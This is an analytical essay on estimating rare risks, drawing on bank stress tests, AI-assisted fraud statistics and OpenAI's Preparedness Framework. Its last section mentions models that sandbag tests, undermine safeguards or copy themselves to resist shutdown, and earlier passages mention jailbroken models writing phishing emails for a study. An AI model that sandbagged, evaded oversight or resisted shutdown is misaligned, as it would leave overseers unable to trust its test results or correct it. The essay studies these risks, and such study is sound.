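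In January 2026 Krystal Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes whose probabilities change as new evidence arrives. Their example was AI-assisted phishing, a sensible place to begin because attacks are frequent enough for researchers to compare some of the model's predictions with what happens. However, the model is therefore easiest to build and correct for a harm that already leaves records.

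For biological weapons, forecasters have relied much more on judgement. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The experts were guessing the chance of the whole disaster, which Rasmussen's team had avoided doing, and they had no long record of past results to check their guesses against. Most expected AI to take years to reach that level, but the researchers found that a model already had. This casts some doubt on the experts' sense of how fast AI was improving, but it does not show whether 1.5% was too high or too low.

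Rasmussen's team left out sabotage because saboteurs, unlike faulty equipment, can adapt to defences, and people who misuse AI can do the same. An attacker who meets a better defence at one step can choose a different route, so a model built from fixed steps may give too much credit to a safeguard that blocks only one of them. Precursors could help, because an attempt that police or developers stopped can reveal which steps the attacker completed and which defences he got past. The NRC could draw on thousands of reports because plants had to file them, but laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents are recent.

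## Banks: from models of past losses to stress tests

Unlike nuclear engineers, who had too few accidents to estimate risk from, banks had plenty of data, because they could look up the price of most of what they traded every working day. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, they used these records to estimate how much they might lose, but the records came mostly from calm years. After the crisis, regulators put more weight on stress tests, which start from a hypothetical crisis. Stress tests can cover disasters that have never happened, but only those that the people designing the tests are willing to imagine.

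### Value at risk

In 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, asked for a report at 4:15 each afternoon on how much the bank could lose if the next day was "a relatively bad day". *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's then director for financial stability, describes how JP Morgan became an early user of value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If the one-day 99% figure is $30 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred.

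A simple way to calculate it is to work out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, about two years. One per cent of 500 is five, so the 99% figure is roughly the loss on the fifth-worst day.

| The 500-day record | Five worst losses ($ million) | 99% value at risk ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days only | 48, 41, 37, 33, 30 | 30 |
| The same, but with the worst loss 100 times larger | 4,800, 41, 37, 33, 30 | 30 |
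| Ten crisis days, with losses from 100 to 190, replace ten ordinary days | 190, 180, 170, 160, 150 | 150 |

In the second row the bank lost $4.8 billion in a day, but its value at risk is the same as in the first. Averaging the five worst losses would fix this, because the average rises from $38 million to $988 million. International rules have since moved towards an average of this kind. But an average of the losses in the first row doesn't reflect the crisis in the third, because events missing from the record don't affect it. If a crash comes on average once in 2,500 trading days, or about every ten years, a 500-day record has an 82% chance of containing none.

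Some banks instead fitted a bell curve to past results to estimate the probability of losses larger than any on record. But the width of the curve still came from the recorded days, and a bell curve makes extreme losses look practically impossible. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said his bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane's explanation was that the model was wrong. He calculated that on a bell curve even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only about once in the age of the universe.

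Haldane blamed much of this on the choice of data. Bankers' models needed huge numbers of frequent observations, which modern computers could supply, but mostly from an unusually calm decade. Longer records existed, but the banks relied on the period with the most plentiful data. British economic growth varied more than four times as much over the long run as it did between 1998 and 2007. When Haldane calculated value at risk for several British banks from their share prices, including data from the crisis raised the figure by almost 60% on average.

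### How UBS lost money on its safest investments

The Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mainly on investments tied to American mortgages. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, traces about half of this to investments that almost everyone had thought virtually free of risk. UBS pooled mortgage-backed bonds and sold claims on each pool in slices. The top slice, called "super senior", lost money only after the slices below it had lost everything, and it had the highest credit rating, AAA. Super senior slices paid so little interest that UBS found them hard to sell, so it kept about $50 billion of them and eventually wrote off $21.7 billion.

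In April 2008, UBS explained to its shareholders why its value at risk had given so little warning. Its analysts had used the AAA rating to choose which price history to apply, and those prices had hardly moved in five years. As a result, even super senior slices with no insurance against loss added little to value at risk. For some other super senior slices, UBS had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4% of losses, because it judged from past prices that this was enough.

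The commission found no evidence that the bank's risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. They trusted their system, and in May 2007 managers in the bond business were still planning growth that would have required higher value-at-risk limits. Most other banks and the regulators made the same mistake. But some competitors had begun to cut their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, so a bank could have found reasons for concern outside its price records.

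Poor management also contributed, and better statistics alone might not have saved UBS. The bank ran stress tests too, but the commission judged their scenarios "far too optimistic". Haldane recalled asking a group of bankers, some years before the crisis, why they tested only for mild trouble. One answered that staff had no incentive to show managers a severe test, because in a real shock that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

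### The US stress test of 2009

In a stress test, analysts specify a crisis and calculate what a bank would lose in it. They do not need to know how likely the crisis is, just as early reactor designers planned for a burst pipe without estimating its probability. The bank must then have enough capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits, to absorb the calculated losses.

Suppose a bank has $11 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. Its capital must be at least 4.5% of that amount, or $4.5 billion. Officials imagine a recession in which the bank loses $9 billion on bad loans and earns $4 billion from its other business. Its capital falls to $6 billion, or 6%, and it passes. If they instead imagine loan losses one and a half times as large, its capital falls to $1.5 billion,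 which is $3 billion below the minimum.

Stress tests still depend on past data, because analysts need to know how many borrowers default when unemployment rises by a given amount, and they usually estimate that from earlier recessions. A test can therefore use an invented crisis worse than any on record but calculate the losses with formulas based on milder ones.

American supervisors ran the most influential stress test between late February and 7 May 2009, when investors feared that several large banks were insolvent. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists reviewed the 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), gave these figures in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009). The supervisors projected up to $600 billion of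 new losses through 2010, as RISMedia (2009) reported, and told ten of the banks to raise $75 billion in total.

The imagined recession was not extreme. Its unemployment rate averaged 8.9% in 2009, below the actual 9.3%, although 2010 turned out better than the scenario.

Investors were relieved all the same. PCBB's *Less Stress Than Expected* (2009), a bankers' newsletter published the next day, attributed this mainly to fears that the results would be worse. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later studied the banks' share prices and found that investors had largely worked out which banks needed capital but had not known how much. Banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors expected lost value compared with the others. This is good evidence that the test gave investors new information, but weaker evidence that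 it ended the panic, because the US Treasury had also promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately.

### Starting from the bank's failure

In an ordinary stress test, analysts assume a crisis and work out whether the bank would survive it. They can also run a reverse stress test, in which they assume the bank has failed and work out what could have caused the failure. The reverse test does not require them to guess in advance which part of the economy will go wrong, because they look for weaknesses in the bank itself.

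The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks, proposed the idea in December 2008 and confirmed it a year later. It applied the rule to most of the firms concerned from 14 December 2010 and to certain investment firms from 28 March 2011. Firms had to identify the scenarios most likely to make their business unviable (Hamilton, 2010). The FSA considered a firm unviable once markets lost confidence in it and others refused to deal with it or provide capital, which may happen long before its capital runs out.

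The British lender Northern Rock shows why this definition matters. It had financed much of its mortgage lending by borrowing in financial markets, and it collapsed in September 2007 when it could no longer borrow enough. A test of how many homeowners might default could easily have missed this risk. An analyst who started from the bank's failure and looked for possible causes would soon have asked what would happen if its own lenders stopped lending.

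Officials had asked something similar about Northern Rock, but that did not prevent its collapse. Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004* (2009) reprints a *Financial Times* report that British authorities had identified the bank as the banking system's weak link in a secret "war game" three years before it collapsed.

Another weakness of reverse tests is that a bank can satisfy the rule by choosing a catastrophe so extreme that no manager would feel obliged to prepare for it. Regulators therefore still have to judge whether the bank has looked for the easiest route to failure. AI evaluators could also work backward, starting from an attack that kills thousands of people and asking which obstacles a model would have to remove.

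### Dexia and the default that officials left out

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, published the results of a stress test of 90 banks. To pass, a bank had to keep its core capital above 5% of its risk-weighted assets through two bad years. Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible* reported that eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion.

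Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, did very well in the stress test. Dexia (2011) reported core capital of €17.0 billion against €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1%. In the imagined crisis, the ratio fell to 10.4%, and only eight other banks had a better result. By October, Dexia needed rescuing, and Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for its Belgian arm.

FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* blames the scenario, which did not include a default by a euro-area government. Dexia held large amounts of these governments' debt, which lost value as the euro crisis deepened. The test also concentrated on capital, but Dexia had financed long-term investments with short-term loans that lenders became unwilling to renew. Dexia failed with its capital far from exhausted, much as the FSA's rule on reverse testing had described.

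The European Commission said that the result did not discredit the test, because markets for government debt had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a poor defence, because a stress test is supposed to show what happens when conditions worsen. A default was also plausible at the time. Six days after the results came out, euro-area leaders agreed on a plan under which Greece's private creditors would take losses.

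Officials had a reason to avoid a scenario with a default. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* stated that the test's assumptions were "intended to restore confidence", and a European authority that published such a scenario might have seemed to be predicting a default. American supervisors had also wanted to restore confidence in 2009, but they found more than half of the banks they tested short of capital and had public money ready to cover the shortfall.

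The Fed's scenarios have also missed risks. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the severe scenario follows the pattern of American recessions since the Second World War, in which unemployment typically rises while inflation and interest rates fall. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw. The Fed had not yet begun stress testing the bank, but its bonds would have gained value in a scenario with falling rates.

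### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed has tested large banks regularly since the crisis, and since 2020 the results have helped set how much capital each bank must hold. A bank whose capital ratio falls further in the test must hold a larger buffer. The Fed published its scenarios every February, after the date of the balance sheets it tested, and only partly described its models.

Banks objected to this secrecy, and industry groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment. It also released the equations behind the models and argued that outsiders could help improve them and that banks could plan better. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, argued in a joint letter with other groups that the Fed must publish the models and scenarios for comment because they determine binding requirements and therefore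 have the force of law.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. In Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. Suppose the Fed's model assigns a loss of 4% to two kinds of loan, but a bank's own analysts expect to lose 3% on one and 8% on the other. If the riskier loans pay more interest, the bank can buy more of them without needing a larger buffer. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and AI developers can exploit published benchmarks similarly by training models on the questions. Barr also feared that banks would neglect their own risk analysis and crowd into the same assets.

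Publishing a single year's scenario is probably less dangerous than publishing the models. Under the proposal, the Fed would test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December and release its draft scenarios by 15 October, too late for banks to rearrange those balance sheets. But the models and the published guides for designing scenarios would stay much the same from year to year, so banks could use them to prepare for later tests.

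The likely size of the effect is disputed. Barr calculated that changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new model relied on estimates from the banking industry. He added that the Fed had accepted that gaming would increase but had not tried to estimate its cost.

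He also expected banks to criticize only the assumptions that raised their requirements. The Fed received five comments on its draft scenarios for 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, and one came from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. With so few responses, public comments may do little to balance the industry's views.

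In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted a scenario for 32 banks in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. It also froze capital buffers until 2027 so it could correct its models first. Barr dissented again, complaining in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that recent changes to the models had made the test less severe. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less in that June's test than in any since the 2020 reform. This may be because the banks had become stronger, the test had become easier, or both.

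The Fed adopted the new rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments on scenarios and major model changes every year, and from 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which makes it somewhat harder to prepare for a single scenario.

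In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bao reports a more radical objection from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets. Appel wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would weaken the legal case for publishing the models, and examiners could change their scenarios without warning. But the Fed would then need another way to decide how much capital each bank should hold.

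## AI-assisted fraud and phishing: what is counted and what is missed

Researchers can test phishing more easily than almost any other AI harm, but reports to the authorities miss most real fraud, even though criminals already use AI for it and victims can complain. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The national reporting service, Report Fraud, received about 349,000 reports directly, or one for every thirteen frauds. Some of those reports came from businesses, which the ONS estimate leaves out, so the share of people who reported was even lower.

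### Why phishing is easy to test

To find out whether AI makes phishing more effective, researchers can send model-written emails to some volunteers and human-written emails to others. Each email contains a link unique to its recipient, so a web server can record who clicks, and the page that opens explains the study. The trial may take only days, and adding a comparison group requires little more than a second batch of emails. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 10% to 15%, researchers need about 700 people in each group, which one large employer can supply.

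In an early trial of this kind, published in late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups. In the group sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts tailored to each person and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote. When a person could correct the system's work, 56% clicked.

Most of the jump from 12% to 54% probably came from tailoring the message rather than from the use of AI, because the experts' emails did just as well. The AI system mainly saved labour, which matters to a criminal who could never have paid an expert to study thousands of targets. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect even a fairly large difference between the system and the experts.

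*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 (11%) clicked on a link. The study sent no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work but does not measure uplift. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

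The study offers little basis for ranking models. Recipients clicked on 8 of the 91 emails from Meta's models and none of the 33 from OpenAI's. But even if every email had the average 4.5% chance of success, a batch of 33 would have a more than one in five chance of getting no clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho and colleagues, describes a much larger trial, which tested training as a defence. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system, whom they had randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none. Training lowered the rate at which people fell for the emails by only 1.7%. The bait mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. A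 click rate therefore means little unless the comparison group received similar bait.

Some researchers use people's ratings of emails, an outcome that is even easier to measure. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails and another rated real phishing emails from an archive. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious, especially when they were personal and the sender was believable. But people who rate emails for a researcher read them differently from people going through their own inbox. The ratings are a proxy for clicks, which are a proxy for stolen money.

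Email is also a small part of fraud. ONS found that in the year to March 2025, victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of frauds. Among the rest, the first contact was a phone call in 39% of cases, an online message or post in 32% and an email in 13%, so email was the first contact in only about 3% of all frauds. The true share is probably higher, because a criminal may use card details that the victim typed into a fake website months earlier, and the victim may never connect the fraud to that website. Even so, researchers who test only email, as Heiding and Lermen acknowledge they did, are studying one of the more easily observed parts of fraud.

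### Complaints to the FBI and the FTC

A fraud enters the FBI's figures when a victim realizes what has happened, knows about the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and sends it a complaint. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints in 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. It also includes the center's first count of complaints that mention AI.

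| Type of crime | All complaints | All losses ($ million) | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 216 | 803 | 10 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 122 | 1,764 | 3 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 8,649 | 4,356 | 632 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 3,047 | 135 | 30 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| All complaints, including other types | 1,008,597 | 20,877 | 22,364 | 893 |

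Phishing ranks first of the 26 types by number of complaints but thirteenth by losses, partly because each complaint gets only one type. If a criminal uses a phishing email to get into a company's accounts and then sends a fake invoice, the loss may appear under business email compromise.

The AI label is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the complaint mentions AI. It can include victims of a fake AI trading robot even if the criminals never used a model, and it leaves out anyone who answered an AI-written message without suspecting it. Fewer than one in 200 phishing complaints mentions AI, but people are bad at judging whether AI wrote a text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants mistook a model for a person in 77% of five-minute conversations. As models write better, fewer victims will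 have a reason to mention AI in a complaint.

The FBI compares the $632 million lost in AI-related investment fraud with the more than $8 billion lost in all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most of the criminals had not used AI. The FBI's breakdown by complaint type also covers only about 768,000 complaints, including about 13,500 that mention AI, and omits about 40% of the AI complaints.

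Dollar losses are a poor measure of some of these crimes. Extortion is the second most common type among complaints that mention AI but accounts for only 0.3% of their losses. Much extortion is sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, and AI can now fake such images. People under 20 sent the FBI 11,316 reports of sextortion in 2025, with average losses of about $115, so a ranking by money would put this crime near the bottom. The FBI calls its figure for ransomware losses artificially low because it normally excludes lost business and repair costs, and because some organizations report no loss at all.

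The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, collects its own fraud reports. In 2025 it received more than a million reports about impostors, with losses of over $3.5 billion, while investment scams cost people more than $7.9 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives the total for all scams. Adding that total to the FBI's figure could count some losses twice, because the FTC also takes in reports from other government agencies.

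Nobody knows how much money people lose to fraud that they don't report. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the FTC estimated their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. Comparisons between age groups are also uncertain. Older people who contacted the FTC were less likely than younger people to have lost money, but this may be because they resist fraud better or because they more often report failed attempts.

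The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) shows how a guess about unreported crime can become a statistic about AI. The campaign group estimates total losses at $148.2 billion and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, each 7.1 times the FBI's figure. It seems to have assumed that people report AI fraud at the same rate as other crimes, although there is no evidence for this and some reason to doubt it. The AI estimate therefore fits Yankelovich's description of giving an arbitrary number to something that is hard to measure. The group also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the total, but the FBI's AI label overlaps with its crime categories, so the total already included those losses.

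### What banks can see

Banks hear about many frauds that the police never do, because customers want their money back. ONS estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. About 3 million involved a loss, and victims recovered all of it in 2.1 million of those cases. Victims who have been fully refunded have little reason to report the fraud to the police as well.

British banks pass fraud information to the authorities through UK Finance, their trade body. Lenders, phone companies and others share cases through Cifas, a non-profit. Cifas members filed more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of any year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*.

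Counts of reported fraud depend on which firms belong to the reporting body and how much they share. In the year to June 2026, fraud reports from UK Finance rose by 79% to around a million. ONS attributes the rise mainly to more engagement with UK Finance's members, and its survey of the public found that fraud had risen by 11%. An analyst who looked only at the UK Finance reports might mistake the rise for an effect of new AI models.

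Banks also lose track of money once it leaves the banking system. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, and the victim's bank may have seen only a customer buying it. When a bank does record a fraud, it usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages that persuaded the customer to pay.

### Banned accounts and news reports

AI developers can see what a criminal asked their model to do, which banks and the police cannot. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks by 2025, and that Anthropic had published similar reports of misuse. A case appears in such a report only if the criminal used that company's model and the company noticed and chose to publish it. Criminals who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers have no account for a developer to close.

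The number of accounts a developer bans is hard to interpret because it may rise when misuse increases or when the developer hires more investigators. A developer who closes an account also seldom learns whether anyone lost money. Developers' misuse reports are most useful for showing what criminals have managed to do. In November 2025, for example, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer systems. A single well-described case like that is good evidence of a capability, even if such attacks are rare.

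Incident databases mostly record cases that reach the news. Editors at the AI Incident Database review cases that people submit, most of which come from news stories, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that collects events from the news automatically. In early 2024, criminals used a faked video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million, and newspapers around the world covered it. But in 70% of the frauds in England and Wales that cost victims money, the victims lost less than £250, and few reporters will write about losses that small.

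The OECD's monthly count of events involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021. Misuse has probably increased, but journalists have also become much more interested in AI, and the count doesn't show how much of the rise is due to each.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than surveys of whole populations. They add that people and institutions often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, which makes it hard to judge how much AI increases the overall risk.

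### How England and Wales found 5.6 million more crimes

The official crime survey once covered fraud almost as poorly as it now covers AI-assisted fraud. Since the early 1980s, interviewers for what is now the Crime Survey for England and Wales have asked people about crimes they experienced in the previous year, including crimes they didn't report to the police. The survey showed crime rising until 1995 and then falling for two decades, but in the mid-2010s the Office for National Statistics (ONS) was still warning readers that it excluded fraud and cybercrime. John Flatley, an ONS statistician, later explained that when the survey began, nobody had considered fraud a significant threat and the internet "had yet to be invented".

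Interviewers began asking about fraud and computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses, in October 2015. At first they asked only half the sample, in case the new questions changed people's other answers, which could then no longer be compared with earlier years. ONS published results for the first full year, which ended in September 2016.

| Measure | Without the new questions | With the new questions |
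|---|---|---|
| Estimated crimes | 6.2 million | 11.8 million |
| Adults who were victims of at least one | 15 in 100 | 22 in 100 |

The 5.6 million extra crimes were 3.6 million frauds and 2.0 million cases of computer misuse. Fraud turned out to be the crime people experienced most often. After earlier estimates, some journalists had reported that the crime rate was about to double. Full Fact's *Did crime rates just double overnight?* explained that the total would jump because of a change in what the survey measured, and that the older kinds of crime were still falling. ONS said that the new total was not comparable with earlier ones and that the first valid comparison would not be possible until January 2018.

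Other records of fraud from the same year would have been confusing. Frauds referred to the police rose by 3%, while the card industry counted 39% more cases, most of which never reached the police.

The survey has since become the best guide to the trend. In the year to June 2026, fraud made up almost half of the crimes it measured and was 34% more common than in the year to March 2017. Computer misuse fell by 54% over the same period, despite rising in the latest year.

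The survey still misses businesses and people in care homes because it covers only private households, and victims cannot describe a fraud they never noticed. According to ONS, the response rate was 48% in the year to March 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. If the people who refuse to take part have different experiences of crime, the estimates will be biased.

Victims often cannot tell whether AI was used, so a survey question about AI would have the same problem as the FBI's label. But interviewers could ask about things victims do know, such as whether the caller sounded like a relative. Researchers have already done this for another AI harm. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. When a harm lacks figures only because nobody has asked the right people about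 it, a government can pay for a survey.

### Using the counts to choose priorities

The case for working on AI-assisted fraud begins with its victims, who need help now. Victims reported some emotional effect in 71% of the frauds that ONS studied, and the Home Office put the total cost of fraud in the year to March 2024 at £14.4 billion. Testers can also find out whether a defence works. The trial at the California hospitals gave managers good reason to move money from annual training, which they might reasonably have believed protected staff, to other defences, such as technology that blocks phishing emails or prevents logins with only a stolen password.

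Fraud forecasts can be checked against new loss figures every year, while people who forecast rarer disasters seldom get such regular feedback. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Steady growth at that rate would mean about $22 billion in 2025, which is close to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion for all internet crime that year. The match does not show that AI caused the growth, because nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without it.

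None of this justifies using the counts to rank fraud against other dangers, since they don't even rank types of fraud consistently. An evaluator who went by complaints would test phishing first, one who went by losses would test investment scams first, and neither would spend much time on criminals who threaten teenagers with faked images. A group that followed the yearly change in bank reports would have moved staff to fraud in 2026 in response to an increase that came from more banks sending in data.

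Fraud also consists mostly of many small losses, which is partly why leading developers leave it out of their most serious risk categories. With millions of cases a year, last year's total predicts next year's fairly well. But a harm that might kill thousands of people once in twenty years will usually be missing from the annual count, as crashes were from the banks' 500-day records. An evaluator who ranks dangers by complaints will put that harm last, even if a capability test has shown that a model makes it easier to cause.

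## How AI developers and other evaluators choose which dangers to test for

The leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each have a policy naming the dangers that could make them delay or restrict a model. All three policies include biological weapons but leave out ordinary fraud, even though fraud has better records. OpenAI has explained its choices in the most detail. Its reasons account for the absence of fraud, but they also show that a danger can get lower priority because nobody knows how to test for it.

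### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a December 2023 policy, sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. OpenAI tests its major new models for abilities in the "tracked categories". If a model reaches the High level in one of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, meaning that it opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The "research categories" cover abilities that might contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI does not yet track.

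To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using only the tools of about 2021.
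5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

None of the five criteria requires a record of past harm, and OpenAI adds in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The 2021 baseline is also stricter than comparing each model with the one before. Under that comparison, every step might seem small, and a large danger could build up without ever counting as new.

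OpenAI drew partly on a framework Meta had published two months earlier. Meta's framework had no separate criterion for measurability, although it called for a threat scenario that testers could simulate.

### Applying the criteria to five dangers

OpenAI has not published a score for each danger but has given reasons for several of its decisions. The entries below are based on those reasons where they exist and otherwise directly on the definitions.

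| Danger | Plausible route to severe harm | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and ordinary fraud | Only as part of a larger attack | Yes | No | Mostly not | Mostly not | Left out |
| Biological weapon | Yes | Through proxies | Yes | Yes, for a novice | Yes | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapon | Yes, but physical barriers are high | Not outside classified work | Yes | Yes, for a small group | Yes | Research |
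| Political persuasion | Disputed | Partly | Not by OpenAI's definition | Disputed | Usually gradual | Left out |
| Model acting against its operators | Not yet worked out in detail | Not well | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Mostly research |

Fraud fails mainly on the severity criterion. Even if true losses were a hundred times the $893 million in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025, they would total about $89 billion, well short of "hundreds of billions". Banks also refund many victims, so much of the harm is reversible. The "net new" criterion is a weaker reason to exclude fraud, because AI lets a lone criminal work on a scale he could not have reached in 2021.

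OpenAI does not say whether many separate crimes count together towards the threshold, which matters for a harm like fraud that is made up of small losses. Meta used almost the same criteria, but its 2025 framework listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI's exclusion of fraud therefore depends on a judgement about how large AI-assisted fraud could become, as well as on the criteria.

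OpenAI's framework covers phishing when it is part of a larger attack. One of the framework's research categories is for models that can carry out a long attack without human direction, including any deception of people that the attack requires.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a severe danger that is not tracked because there is no test for it. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones, but the 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories. OpenAI explained that a bomb needs fissile material and specialized equipment, which are very hard to get, and that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside classified work. The physical barriers are evidence that an attack is less likely, while the classification only explains why OpenAI cannot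 assess how likely it is.

Outside experts may be able to measure dangers that an AI developer cannot. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff can question a model using knowledge that the company's own employees may not have. OpenAI also said it would consult national security officials.

OpenAI had also tracked political persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now handles it through rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

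OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework even though it had been running several persuasion tests, including one in which a model played a con artist and tried to talk another model into giving it money. That test was the closest OpenAI had to a fraud test, and it lost its place in the framework too. The main reason for the removal was how the framework defines severity, which is measured in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A manipulated election might cause few deaths or grave injuries and have no agreed dollar value. When evaluators define severity in countable units, they make some harms look small before running any tests.

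### Autonomy and the missing tests

OpenAI split up the 2023 framework's single category for model autonomy. It now tracks self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because it considers this a distinct danger with its own tests. A model's ability to carry out long attacks without direction and its ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown became research categories. OpenAI said its accounts of how these two abilities would cause severe harm were not mature enough for tracking.

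OpenAI also created research categories for models that undermine their safeguards and for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Measuring sandbagging only partially is a problem because it can make other tests unreliable. For example, a model that hid its knowledge of biology would score as safe in a tracked category.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk. But requiring risks to be measurable has a practical defence. OpenAI's safeguards start when a model crosses a threshold, and if nobody can tell when that has happened, the safeguards will either never start or apply to every model.

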